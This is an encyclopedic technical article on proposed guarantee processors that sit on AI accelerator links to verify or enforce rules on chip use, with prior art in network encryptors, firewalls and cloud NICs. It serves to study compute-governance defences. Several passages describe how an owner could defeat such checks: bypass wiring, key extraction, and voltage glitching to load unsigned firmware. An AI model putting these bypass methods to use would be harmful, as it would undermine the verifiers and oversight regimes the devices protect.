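# Guarantee processors placed on the links of AI accelerators

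## AI accelerators, their links and the data that crosses them

A guarantee processor is a proposed small, secure processor, open to outside audit, that would check claims about how an owner uses an AI chip or enforce rules on that use. In one version, it sits on the links that join the chip to the rest of the computer, so that instructions and data have to pass through it. The fullest account of this version is *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a report for ARIA, a British public agency that funds speculative research. This version is still only a design, and the prototype mentioned in the report measures a chip's power draw and does not sit on a data link. Whether the design could work depends a good deal on what crosses those links and how fast.

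An AI accelerator is a chip for the arithmetic of neural networks, mainly multiplying large matrices. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs); AMD's Instinct chips and Google's TPUs do the same job. Developers of the largest models run many thousands of accelerators on a single task and now often buy them by the rack. A current example is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. NVIDIA (2026) presented the platform in January 2026, and the company now describes the rack on its product page as being in full production.

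### The package and its links

An accelerator is a sealed package that holds several pieces of silicon, called dies. A Rubin package contains two compute dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM is working memory built in layers and joined to the compute dies by thousands of very short wires. The HBM4 standard allows 2,048 data wires per stack at 8 gigabits per second each, or about 2 terabytes per second (TB/s), according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes (GB) of HBM, which holds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the intermediate results of the chip's work. Traffic between the compute dies and HBM stays inside the package. SemiAnalysis describes two further small dies in the package that carry traffic to the outside, one for the link to the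 CPU and a larger one for the links to other GPUs.

The CPU is the accelerator's host and sends it work over a link called the host interface. In many servers this link is PCIe, a general-purpose standard that also connects drives and network cards. NVIDIA's own racks use a faster link, NVLink-C2C ("chip-to-chip"), which gives the CPU and GPU a single address space, so a program can treat the memory of both as one pool. The CPU sends the work as programs called kernels. A kernel usually does a small piece of work, such as one matrix multiplication, and a model runs as a long sequence of kernels.

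GPUs in the same rack exchange data over NVLink, a scale-up link, meaning one that is very fast but confined to a single server or rack. In the NVL72, every GPU reaches every other through one switch. The scale-out network extends beyond the rack and is slower, but it can join thousands of machines. A network interface controller (NIC) connects a server or accelerator to this network. Each tray of four Rubin GPUs has four boards of ConnectX-9 NICs. It also has a BlueField-4, a NIC combined with a 64-core CPU that handles storage and security, according to NVIDIA's technical account of the platform.

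Much of this traffic bypasses the CPU's cores. Direct memory access (DMA) lets one device read or write another's memory once software has set up the transfer, so a NIC can fetch results directly from HBM. Petrie and Aarne point out that NVIDIA also supports such access for other companies' devices, although NVIDIA's protected mode at the time blocked it.

### One training step

Suppose a developer is training a mixture-of-experts model across many racks. Each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts, which sit on different GPUs.

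The step starts on the CPU, which takes a batch of text from storage, already converted into token numbers, and sends it over the host interface with commands to launch kernels. A kernel's code normally crosses once and then stays in the accelerator's memory, so later launches need only a short command with addresses and sizes. All this amounts to little data, since a million tokens at four bytes each take up 4 megabytes.

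In the forward pass that follows, the compute dies read weights from HBM, multiply them with the batch and write the results, known as activations, back to HBM, layer after layer. One GPU seldom holds a whole layer of a large model. Where developers have split a matrix across several GPUs, each GPU produces only a partial sum, and the GPUs have to combine these sums before the next layer can begin. They do this over NVLink in an all-reduce, which leaves every GPU with the total. Tokens also travel to the GPUs that hold their experts, and back. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* attributes the demand for bandwidth between processors to this exchange among experts. The NVLink switches do part of the all-reduce addition themselves, which NVIDIA says cuts all-reduce traffic by up to half. A GPU may therefore receive a sum from the switch rather than data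 that another GPU sent.

The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse and produces a gradient for each weight, which measures how the model's error changes as that weight changes. Meanwhile, other racks have processed different text with their own copies of the model. To keep the copies identical, the racks average their gradients by exchanging data through their NICs. Each GPU then updates its share of the weights in HBM. Little returns to the CPU except the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were, though the weights also go to storage from time to time as a checkpoint.

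Real runs are less orderly than this. Software overlaps the stages to keep the compute dies busy, and how developers divide a model affects which links carry the traffic.

### One inference request

Inference is running a trained model. A user's prompt reaches the data centre over the ordinary network, a CPU turns it into token numbers, and these cross the host interface to the accelerator. A prompt of 10,000 tokens is only about 40 kilobytes.

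The accelerator first processes the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill. For each token it computes keys and values, intermediate results that later tokens will need, and stores them in HBM as the KV cache. It then generates the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. Every decoding step reads the active weights and the accumulated cache from HBM but does little arithmetic with them. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical comparison of the rack with its predecessors, therefore lists decoding with a large cache among the workloads that gain most from memory bandwidth. If the weights and cache on one GPU total 100 GB, a memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s allows at most 192 steps a second. Each step moves 100 GB inside the package and outputs one token number per user.

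When the experts are spread across several GPUs, decoding also sends activations over NVLink at every step, as training does. Part of the KV cache can move over NVLink-C2C to the CPU's memory, and the BlueField-4 can place the cache in shared storage for a later request. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* lists routing this cache among the CPU's main tasks, along with scheduling. At the end, the token numbers go back to the CPU, which turns them into text and sends it to the user.

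### Bandwidth, and how manufacturers count it

Petrie and Aarne give bandwidth figures for the H100, NVIDIA's leading accelerator of 2022. The values for the two later generations come from NVIDIA's technical account and, for Rubin's HBM and NVLink, from NVIDIA's current product page. All are peak specifications per GPU unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Link | Typical contents | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin (2026) | What the figure counts |
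|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM (inside the package) | Weights, activations, gradients, KV cache | about 3 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | Reads and writes together, on shared wires |
| NVLink (scale-up) | Partial sums, activations on their way to experts | 900 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s | Both directions |
| NVLink-C2C (host interface) | Kernels, commands, input, KV cache held by the CPU | none in ordinary servers | 900 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s per CPU and pair of GPUs | Both directions |
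| PCIe (host interface, NICs, drives) | Kernels, commands, input; network and storage traffic | 128 GB/s | 256 GB/s | 256 GB/s | Both directions |
| NICs (scale-out) | Gradients, checkpoints, KV cache | not given | 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s) | 1.6 Tb/s (200 GB/s) | One direction |

Petrie and Aarne don't say whether their bandwidth figures cover one direction or both, but NVIDIA's figures imply both. The 900 GB/s for NVLink belongs to a series that NVIDIA continues with 1,800 GB/s for Blackwell, and NVIDIA elsewhere labels the Blackwell number bidirectional. An H100 can therefore send 450 GB/s and receive 450 GB/s over NVLink at once. PCIe bandwidth doubles with each generation. NVIDIA lists 256 GB/s as the bidirectional figure for the sixth generation, so the 128 GB/s for the H100's fifth-generation PCIe must also cover both directions.

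NIC bandwidth is usually quoted in bits and for one direction, whereas NVLink bandwidth is quoted in bytes and for both directions combined. The 800 Gb/s (100 GB/s) that Petrie and Aarne quote for a modern NIC refers to the ConnectX-8, which NVIDIA pairs with Blackwell and not with the H100. In each direction, NVLink's 450 GB/s is 4.5 times the NIC's bandwidth, not nine times as its headline figure of 900 GB/s would suggest.

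NVIDIA's product page lists Rubin's networking bandwidth as 0.45 TB/s for both directions combined, slightly more than twice 200 GB/s. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet gave the equivalent of 0.4 TB/s. TechRadar reports that the company has not explained the increase, but the difference equals what one BlueField-4 per tray would add, with its 800 Gb/s shared among four GPUs.

NVIDIA has also lowered two of Rubin's bandwidth figures without an announcement. Until September 2026 its product page advertised 22 TB/s for HBM and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink, and some other NVIDIA pages still show the old values. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* relays a report that signals on the NVLink wires were not clean enough at the intended frequency. AMD lists 23.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of scale-up bandwidth for its competing MI455X, but neither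 company's figures are independent measurements.

The links differ so much in speed that programmers keep the heaviest traffic inside the package wherever they can. At Rubin's peak rates, the compute dies can read 40 GB of gradients (20 billion two-byte values) from HBM in about 2 milliseconds, while sending them to another GPU over NVLink takes about 27 milliseconds and sending them out through the NICs takes 200. The gap has also widened, as HBM became 6.4 times as fast from the H100 to Rubin, NVLink 3.3 times and PCIe twice.

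### Attestation, confidential computing and authenticated encryption

Accelerators and NICs already contain some of the security machinery that a guarantee processor would need.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. The device holds a private key in protected hardware. At start-up it computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software it loads and signs that hash with the key. Anyone with the matching public key, normally from the manufacturer, can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they expected.

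Confidential computing uses hardware to isolate a running program from everyone else with access to the machine, including the company operating it. The protected area, called a trusted execution environment, keeps data encrypted wherever it would otherwise be exposed and uses attestation to prove that the protection is on. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, NVIDIA's early-access version covered a single server. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet describes one environment covering all the CPUs and GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack and the NVLink connections between them, so that part of their description is out of date. Petrie and Aarne also noted that NVIDIA did not claim security against sophisticated physical tampering, and that researchers sometimes find serious flaws in such environments that an attacker can exploit without opening the machine.

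Authenticated encryption hides a message and lets the recipient detect any change to it. The common method on fast links is AES-GCM. The sender generates a stream of pseudo-random bits from a secret key, a nonce (a number that must never repeat under that key) and a running counter, then combines the stream with the data bit by bit. The sender also computes a short tag from the encrypted data and the key. The recipient, who has the same key, recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. The stream does not depend on the data, so hardware can prepare it in advance, which is a large part of why AES-GCM suits fast links.

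### Why a verifier might want its own processor

The owner is the party that operates the accelerators, and a verifier is a party that wants assurance about their use, such as a regulator or a rival government. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) starts with the rival government. Major states hesitate to restrain their own AI programmes without assurance that competitors are doing the same, yet full inspection would reveal secrets, and an inspector whom every side trusts is hard to find. Attestation from the accelerator itself is not enough, because the accelerator's design is proprietary and its keys come from a manufacturer based in one of the countries concerned. Attestation also does not stop an owner from running other software with the protection switched off. A separate processor can be small and comparatively slow, and its designers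 can publish everything about it without exposing the accelerator's trade secrets. The links are a good place for it because an accelerator can do no useful work without input. A processor that all input must cross can observe that input, and potentially block it, without relying on what the accelerator reports about its own workings. The argument is much weaker where the verifier trusts the manufacturer. For domestic regulation, Petrie and Aarne think that software backed by confidential computing may be enough, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to break it.

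## What it means to interpose a guarantee processor

Interposing a guarantee processor means placing it, or a part it controls, so that every path into and out of the accelerator runs through it. Petrie and Aarne call a component in this position an interlock. Arriving traffic waits in a buffer, a small temporary store, until the interlock passes it on, so the processor can read, delay or stop the traffic. A processor that relies on a tap, which only copies traffic to another device, can report a violation but cannot hold the data back.

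The guarantee processor need not move all the data itself. Petrie and Aarne would prefer to give it control over the encryption hardware and direct access to one simple part of the path, such as the buffer, while ordinary circuitry does the rest of the high-speed work. They also mention an easier version that does no encryption and only reads the buffer, which is just a tap unless the processor can also keep the buffer from emptying.

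Which paths need an interlock depends on where the designer draws the boundary. A boundary around a single Rubin package crosses NVLink, NVLink-C2C and PCIe, so each needs an interlock. A boundary around a whole rack keeps NVLink and NVLink-C2C inside, which leaves the scale-out NICs, the BlueField-4 units and, if the rack is designed like its predecessor, a separate management network. The links that cross the rack boundary are slower, but much more traffic stays inside it and never passes through an interlock.

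### The reference-monitor test

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel working for the US Air Force, set a standard in computer security for checkpoints of this kind. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer safely, even if one of them was a hostile programmer. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Any mechanism that implements a reference monitor must always be invoked, must be tamper-proof, and must be small enough for analysts to test completely.

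Anderson showed how the Honeywell 635 failed. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, which did most of its work with that confinement switched off. The check was therefore not always invoked. GCOS III could itself be counted as the checking mechanism, but it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

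An interlock meets the "always invoked" condition only on the links it covers. Anderson noted that if the check does not run for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the remaining conditions themselves. The same applies to interlocks. If a designer puts them only on the scale-out NICs of a Vera Rubin rack, the CPUs can still send the GPUs any kernel over NVLink-C2C, so the verifier has to trust the CPUs and all the software they run, which is not small. An interlock outside the package also does not mediate traffic between the compute dies and HBM.

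The 1972 study is little help on tampering, because Anderson left physical protection out of the concept and assumed that existing measures would secure the building, the terminals and the communication lines. The Air Force owned its computers and worried about their users, whereas here the verifier worries about the owner, who has the machine and can work on it with tools for as long as it likes. Placing the guarantee processor on a link does not protect it from tampering, so the design also needs a physical enclosure.

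The proposal looks best on size when the rules are simple, because a processor that only compares connections with a list of permitted ones could be small. Ideally, Petrie and Aarne would also have it recheck the work of one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors (the repeated arithmetic units) on a Blackwell chip, and they even consider having a language model read the usage logs locally. Each added ability gives auditors more hardware or code to examine. If the processor sits inside an 800 Gb/s NIC, which is itself complicated, Petrie and Aarne suggest confining the guarantee logic to a submodule. That works only if the rest of the NIC cannot send traffic around the submodule.

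Anderson also warned that designers have little chance of securing a system by retrofit. This objection seems serious because Petrie and Aarne favour a retrofit. It applies less to an interlock than to the operating systems of 1972, which needed checks added throughout their code, because an interlock requires no changes inside the accelerator. But accelerators have several fast routes to the outside, and a retrofit has to find and close every one.

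### From the 2024 memo to the 2025 reports

*FlexHEG* is short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, meaning a guarantee processor with updatable rules inside a secure enclosure. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, calls the processor a compliance processor and gives the interlock a narrower job than it later had. Executable instructions must pass through this "accelerator interlock" before they load into the main chip, but data does not have to. The interlock is also only one of several suggested inputs to the compliance processor, alongside performance counters, a tamper-protected clock, messages from other compliance processors and, optionally, the chip's location.

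The memo is much stricter about evasion. It requires that any technically viable way around the check, even highly sophisticated physical tampering, leave the device permanently inoperable. The expected benefit was privacy, because with all checking done on the device, governments would need no chip registries or human inspections.

The original concept came from David Dalrymple (davidad), whose talk *flexHEG* describes a secure coprocessor that blocks any code it has not checked and approved. The first design put the coprocessor on a separate die because the plan was to demonstrate the idea with an existing NVIDIA processor. In a future chip, it could be an isolated area of the same die as the main processor, as Intel's Management Engine is in many Intel CPUs.

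By April 2025 the interlock had grown from one input among several into a design for the whole system, and it carried data as well as instructions. Petrie and Aarne include data because each accelerator in a large training run, viewed alone, may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplications. The processor has to follow the data passing between accelerators to detect that thousands of them are working on one model.

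The definition of flexHEG widened in the same month, for other reasons. In an appendix to their overview, Petrie and colleagues (Dalrymple among them) recall the original vision of a device that would enforce an internationally agreed set of rules by itself. It would have no software bugs and would resist all tampering. No authority would need to receive reports from it or know where it was. Some rules would limit future rules, so that nobody could later use the device for surveillance.

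They concluded that key parts of this were probably out of reach, at least in early versions. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, and many safety properties of AI models are not defined precisely enough for an automatic check. When the device cannot settle a question by itself, someone outside has to receive some information. No one could justify fully trusting a new mechanism before it had been widely used, so early devices would probably need occasional inspections, and inspectors would need a register of who owns the chips and where they are. These requirements give up much of what the memo had promised. Limiting future rules would require a formal language for rules and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could ever correct. States might also see binding rules on their own chips as a violation of sovereignty.

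The wider definition keeps the open design and updatable rules but makes enforcement optional. A device that can't block anything now counts as a flexHEG if its owner chooses to send a verifier signed evidence, so interposition is one option among several. A tap or a power meter may be enough for a verifier who only wants evidence, but preventing a forbidden workload still requires something that can stop it.

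### Where the processor could sit

Petrie and Aarne list four ways to build an interlock: as a block on the accelerator's die, as a chiplet (a small separate die) near it, as part of HBM, or as a relay or switch on a link. A replacement NIC is an example of the last. They also consider two positions off the main data path. The table follows their account, but most of the third column is inferred from each position.

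| Placement | What it could see | What it could stop | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on the accelerator die | Traffic entering the die and, with suitable connections, the chip's internal state | Commands and data before they reach the arithmetic units | Accelerator designer, years ahead |
| Chiplet near the die | Traffic on any link routed through it | The same traffic | Accelerator designer and whoever assembles the package |
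| Part of HBM | Weights, activations and gradients in that memory | Reads and writes to that memory | HBM manufacturer and accelerator designer |
| Relay or switch on a link | All traffic on that link, if it is readable | All traffic on that link | Data-centre operator, and the link's designer if the link is proprietary |
| Replacement NIC | Scale-out traffic, and HBM contents through DMA where the accelerator allows it | Scale-out traffic | Data-centre operator, plus the NIC maker if it adapts an existing model |
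| Device in a PCIe slot | HBM contents through DMA where the accelerator allows it | No traffic between other components | Data-centre operator, and perhaps the accelerator designer to permit DMA |
| Server management module | Board data such as power use, and possibly HBM contents through DMA | No traffic on the main data path | Data-centre operator and server designer |

The positions in the upper rows give the best view but require the most work from the manufacturer. A block on the die is also hard to leave out, because it is made from the same mask as the rest of the chip, whereas an owner could divert accelerators before anyone fitted them with a NIC. HBM is an attractive position because every leading accelerator needs it and few companies can make it. A processor there could take snapshots of memory and recheck a sample of the calculations. But the memory had little or no programmable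 logic when Petrie and Aarne wrote, although manufacturers were trying to add some. An interlock there would also have to keep up with the fastest traffic in the system.

Building the processor into the chip would also be slow. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for the manufacturer to change all its leading designs. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years, an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI, for the previous generation of chips to stop being useful for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so even a start in April 2025 would have meant finishing around the end of 2028 at the earliest. Petrie and Aarne's design goals called for large-scale deployment by 2027.

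The two positions in the bottom rows are much easier to fill. Trays in the Blackwell version of the NVL72 have eight PCIe slots for drives, some of which may be empty, and an operator can replace the server management module without replacing the motherboard. However, traffic between other components doesn't pass through a device in either position. The device has to request the data it needs, and the reply travels through other components that a capable owner might alter to return false contents.

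Petrie and Aarne choose the NIC as the first target because it is the most capable component that an outside group could plausibly change. It already sits on the path between servers. Modern NICs have programmable processors and hardware that encrypts traffic as it passes through, and many can read HBM through DMA. Operators already swap NICs. Amazon fits its own in its NVL72 racks, and its Nitro system uses a network card as a security boundary. Petrie and Aarne propose that an outside effort costing $10 million to $100 million first study existing NICs and then design an open guarantee processor to go inside future ones. They estimate that the design alone would take 10 to 40 person-years. If integration goes smoothly, they think deployment could follow within two to four years, which would be 2027 at the earliest, counting from their report.

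The main practical obstacle is that large cloud companies have their own hardware and protocols for managing and encrypting their networks. Petrie and Aarne think a flexHEG version could probably replace these, but that the change would have drawbacks.

A more basic difficulty is that some of an accelerator's traffic bypasses the NIC. Kernels arrive over the host interface and partial sums over NVLink, so the NIC does not meet the strict definition of an interlock for a single accelerator. A job that fits on the 72 GPUs of one rack can run without using the scale-out NICs. The NIC becomes a proper interlock only if the boundary surrounds the whole rack and equivalent devices guard the storage and management connections. It can then control how racks combine and anything that enters or leaves a rack. For a verifier concerned about training runs across thousands of accelerators, that may be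 the most useful thing to control.

### Taps, firmware and telemetry

A tap adds no delay, and the link keeps working if the tap fails. It also needs fewer upgrades than an interlock, which has to keep pace with each new generation of links. A tap could trigger a switch that cuts the accelerator's power, but the offending data would already have arrived.

Accelerator firmware, the low-level code that runs on a chip's own management processors, can have more access than any interlock. According to Petrie and Aarne, each NVIDIA GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 such processors, one of which can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. Modified firmware could, for example, stop the chip unless it regularly received a fresh licence. But the verifier would again have to trust the manufacturer, because the chip accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Physical attacks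 also remain possible. An attacker can disturb the supply voltage just as the chip checks the signature, which may cause an unprotected chip to accept unsigned code.

NVIDIA already runs a third kind of checking system, Fleet Intelligence, which relies on software on the host. Wccftech described an early, optional version that indicated the country where a chip was operating. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that the system became generally available in May 2026 as a free monitoring service. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require non-US neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, to use the service. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) gives the company's reason as possible smuggling and diversion of its chips.

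The service depends on an open-source program on each server. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the program has read-only access to telemetry (routine measurements of the equipment's state) and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems add attestation. The service also uses communication delays to judge location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

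None of the accelerator's work passes through this program, so it cannot hold a workload back. It helps establish which chip is where, but not what the chip is computing, and the verifier has to trust NVIDIA. An owner who deleted the program would leave a gap in the record, and the consequences would depend on NVIDIA and the US government. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that the company has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties, although it plans to physically inspect exported chips. But Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, while no one has yet deployed an interlock.

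### The accelerator as a black box

An interlock might work without any knowledge of the accelerator's interior, which Petrie and Aarne expect to make new types of accelerator quicker to support. They state the idea briefly, but the argument needs at least these premises:

1. An accelerator can do useful work only with instructions and data that it has received from outside.
2. All instructions and data that enter or leave it pass through the interlock.
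3. The guarantee processor can read what passes.
4. The guarantee processor can stop what it does not approve.
5. The rule in question concerns what enters and leaves, or something that the processor can reliably work out from it.

If all five hold, the processor can enforce the rule whatever goes on inside the package.

Premise 1 is plausible, but only over the whole life of the chip. Kernels and weights from an earlier job may still be in memory, so the guarantee processor has to watch from a clean start, for instance after the accelerator has been off long enough to clear its memory. Premise 2 depends on the wiring, which the owner controls. Premise 3 fails if the CPU and accelerator encrypt their traffic with keys that the guarantee processor lacks, as they do in NVIDIA's protected mode. Premise 4 requires an interlock rather than a tap.

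Premise 5 limits the argument most. An interlock on every link can enforce a rule that these 500 accelerators may exchange data only with one another, whatever the make of chip, because that rule concerns only traffic. But for a limit on the amount of computation, Petrie and Aarne say that kernels reveal the nature of a workload if one trusts the accelerator to execute its instructions, and the black-box view was supposed to remove the need for that trust. They therefore claim only that an interlock *reduces* the need to understand or trust the interior, and they suggest supplementing it with DMA reads of memory and recalculation of random samples.

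### Why the interlock needs an enclosure

The owner of an ordinary server can defeat even a perfectly designed interlock inside it. They can unplug the interlock and fit a normal NIC, or solder a wire around it. With more effort, they can extract its secret keys and forge its signed statements. Encryption protects traffic on the far side of the interlock, but data between the interlock and the accelerator may be unencrypted, and only a physical barrier protects it. Premise 2 of the black-box argument therefore depends on the strength of the secure enclosure, a housing around both devices that reveals tampering or responds to it.

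The housing needed depends on the adversary. A covert adversary breaks the rules only if it can avoid detection, so a housing that shows damage, combined with inspections, may be enough. An overt adversary, such as a state that openly abandons a treaty, doesn't mind being detected, so the housing has to detect the intrusion and permanently disable the accelerator before the intruder reaches the interlock. Petrie and Aarne suggest, among other methods, capacitors that send a destructive voltage through critical parts of the chip. That would suit a retrofit because it doesn't require changing the main die.

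The enclosure could surround one chip, one tray, a rack or in principle an entire data centre. A rack-sized enclosure suits the NIC design and needs less adaptation to each accelerator, but the machines inside will sometimes need repair. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that had 466 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a group of 72 accelerators would have one about every 26 days. Not every interruption requires somebody to open a machine, but confirmed hardware problems accounted for 78% of the unexpected ones. Designers could seal in spare accelerators so that the rack can keep running after a few failures. The enclosure also has to let out heat, up to 1,200 watts per chip for NVIDIA's B200.

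Manufacturers have sold tamper-responsive housings for decades, but for small cryptographic devices that run much cooler. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such devices, and no public report that anyone had broken them. They still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

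## Earlier devices placed in line: encryptors, firewalls and data diodes

Engineers have put security devices on network links for decades. Cloud companies later moved similar devices into individual servers, and computer architects have designed checkpoints between an accelerator and its host's memory. These precedents show that much of an interlock's job is feasible, but they provide less evidence about whether it would withstand attacks by the machine's owner or keep up with a link as fast as NVLink.

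### Network encryptors

A military in-line encryptor is a box with two network ports. One connects to a protected local network and carries readable data, and the other connects to an untrusted network and carries only encrypted data. The box encrypts each outgoing packet in full, including its addresses, and puts it inside a new packet addressed to the encryptor at the destination. It discards any arriving packet that lacks a valid authentication tag. The computers behind the box need no changes and never hold its keys. In the United States, the National Security Agency certifies such encryptors for classified traffic and supplies their keys.

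Discarding untagged packets, as encryptors do, would be valuable in an interlock. If someone runs a cable around one encryptor, the encryptor at the other end rejects the unencrypted traffic, so a bypass works only if somebody also tampers with the far end. However, an owner who controls a whole data centre can reach both ends.

Commercial versions often combine the encryptor with the NIC. The Next Platform's *Server Encryption With An FPGA Offload Boost* describes the Innova card from Mellanox, which adds an FPGA (a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture) to a ConnectX-4 Lx NIC. Customers wanted to encrypt traffic on every server with IPsec, a standard protocol for securing internet packets, but had found that encrypting in software performed poorly. NVIDIA has since bought Mellanox, and the ConnectX-9 in a Vera Rubin tray belongs to the same family.

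### Firewalls and data diodes

A firewall checks each packet's header, which gives its source and destination, against a list of rules and drops the packet if the rules don't permit it. A stateful firewall also keeps track of open connections, so it can admit a reply but refuse an unsolicited packet that looks like one. Some firewalls also inspect the contents of packets, which requires either unencrypted traffic or the decryption keys. An interlock that only restricted a group of accelerators to exchanging data with one another would be little more than a firewall, but an interlock could not enforce a limit on computation using headers alone.

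The owner of an in-line firewall has to decide whether it should pass or block traffic when it fails. Some models have a relay that joins the two cables if the power goes out, which keeps the network running without protection. In a guarantee processor, such a relay would let an attacker bypass the rules by cutting the power. The guarantee processor therefore has to block traffic when it fails, which means that every fault in it stops useful work.

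A data diode's hardware lets traffic through in one direction only. In its simplest form, it is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has nothing that can send light back, so no software fault or stolen password can reverse the flow. A power station can use a diode to publish readings from its control system without exposing that system to the internet. An intelligence agency can install one in the opposite direction, to bring files into a classified network without letting anything out.

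Most network protocols rely on acknowledgements from the receiver, which a diode cannot carry. A helper computer on the sending side therefore produces them. Because this computer cannot detect lost packets, it usually sends redundant data that the receiver can use to repair gaps.

Of the devices here, a diode comes closest to meeting Anderson's requirement that a checking mechanism be small enough to test completely, because an inspector can examine the optics directly. But it would make a poor interlock, since GPUs exchange partial sums in both directions and even a simple inference request needs an answer. A diode might be more useful next to a tap. The owner could then be confident that the verifier's equipment cannot send anything into the data centre, though the verifier would still receive whatever the tap copied.

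### Microsoft's FPGAs between server and switch

Microsoft's Catapult project is the best-documented case of a programmable device on the network link of every server. *A Cloud-Scale Acceleration Architecture* (Caulfield, Chung et al., 2016) describes an FPGA board with one cable to the server's NIC and another to the rack's network switch, so that all the server's traffic crosses the FPGA. Microsoft also used the FPGAs to rank Bing search results while traffic passed through them.

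Encryption was the first networking job. Software on the server sets up an encrypted connection and gives the FPGA a key. The FPGA then checks each packet's header and, if the packet belongs to an encrypted connection, looks up the key and encrypts or decrypts the packet. Programs at both ends send and receive unencrypted data. The FPGA handled the link's full 40 gigabits per second (Gb/s). The same work would have occupied about five CPU cores with AES-GCM and at least fifteen with an older method, AES-CBC with SHA-1.

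The worst-case delay was 11 microseconds for a 1,500-byte packet, compared with about 4 in software. This was with the older method, which must finish encrypting each 16-byte block before starting the next. To avoid idling, the FPGA takes one block from each of 33 packets in turn. A 1,500-byte packet has 94 blocks, so it takes about 3,100 clock cycles. AES-GCM doesn't have this dependency between blocks, and Caulfield and colleagues report significantly lower latency with it. A guarantee processor would therefore probably add less than 11 microseconds on a similar link.

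They also tested reliability on 5,760 servers. After a month of copied search traffic, two FPGAs had failed permanently. Bit flips in the FPGAs' configuration were more common, at about one per 1,025 machine-days, or five to six a day across all the servers. The boards scan for these errors and repair them roughly every 30 seconds. A search engine can tolerate an error for that long, but in an interlock the flipped bit might be in the circuit that blocks traffic. A fixed-function chip would avoid this problem, though it would be harder to update.

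Microsoft later used the same arrangement as a firewall, which *Azure Accelerated Networking* (Firestone, Putnam and colleagues, 2018) describes. Customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud rent virtual machines, several of which share one server. Microsoft's software on the server normally applies the access rules to the virtual machines' traffic. Giving a virtual machine direct access to the NIC is faster but bypasses that software, so Microsoft moved the enforcement to the FPGA.

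When the first packet of a new connection arrives, the FPGA sends it to the software, which finds all the rules that apply and combines them into one table entry. The FPGA handles later packets by looking up that entry, without using the CPU. The table holds 2,048 connections on the chip and about a million in the board's own memory. When Microsoft changes a rule, it also raises a version number, and the next packet of each connection goes back to the software for a new decision.

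This division of labour suits a guarantee processor, which could make a slow decision once and then use simple circuitry to apply it at full speed. But it works only for rules that can be checked from the first packet. A connection that has been allowed may later carry gradients from a forbidden training run, and a table of connections would not show the change.

By 2018 Microsoft had been fitting these boards to all new Azure servers for more than two years, in a fleet of over a million servers. A single connection reached 31 Gb/s, compared with about 5 Gb/s in software, and the average one-way delay between virtual machines fell from 50 to 17 microseconds. The boards drew 17 to 19 watts. The speed-up came from replacing slow software on the path with an FPGA. GPUs on NVLink already exchange data without such software, so a guarantee processor there could only add delay.

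Firestone and colleagues also considered NICs that pass packets through many general-purpose processor cores. They often saw delays of 10 microseconds or more at 40 Gb/s and above, and they doubted the approach would scale to 100 Gb/s and beyond. They were judging the products of their time, but the result supports keeping the guarantee processor's cores off the main data path.

### Amazon's Nitro cards

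Amazon's Nitro cards are separate computers, with their own processors and firmware, that connect to a server over PCIe and provide its network and storage. Another Nitro chip protects the server's boot firmware. On the servers Amazon rents as "bare metal", the customer controls the main CPU and can run any operating system on it. The customer's traffic still has to go through the Nitro card, and Amazon does not have to trust any software on the main CPU. This design is stricter than Azure's, in which software on the server's CPU sets the rules.

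Nitro is therefore good evidence that a card can restrain someone who controls all the software on a machine. But Nitro customers never touch the machine, which is in Amazon's building, so the card does not have to survive physical attacks from them.

Amazon also says that its own staff cannot log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory. This restricts the owner of the hardware, and in that respect Nitro is closer to a guarantee processor than most firewalls are. However, Amazon designs the cards and signs their firmware, so it could presumably remove the restriction with an update. A rival government would therefore have little reason to rely on the restriction.

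### Checkpoints between an accelerator and host memory

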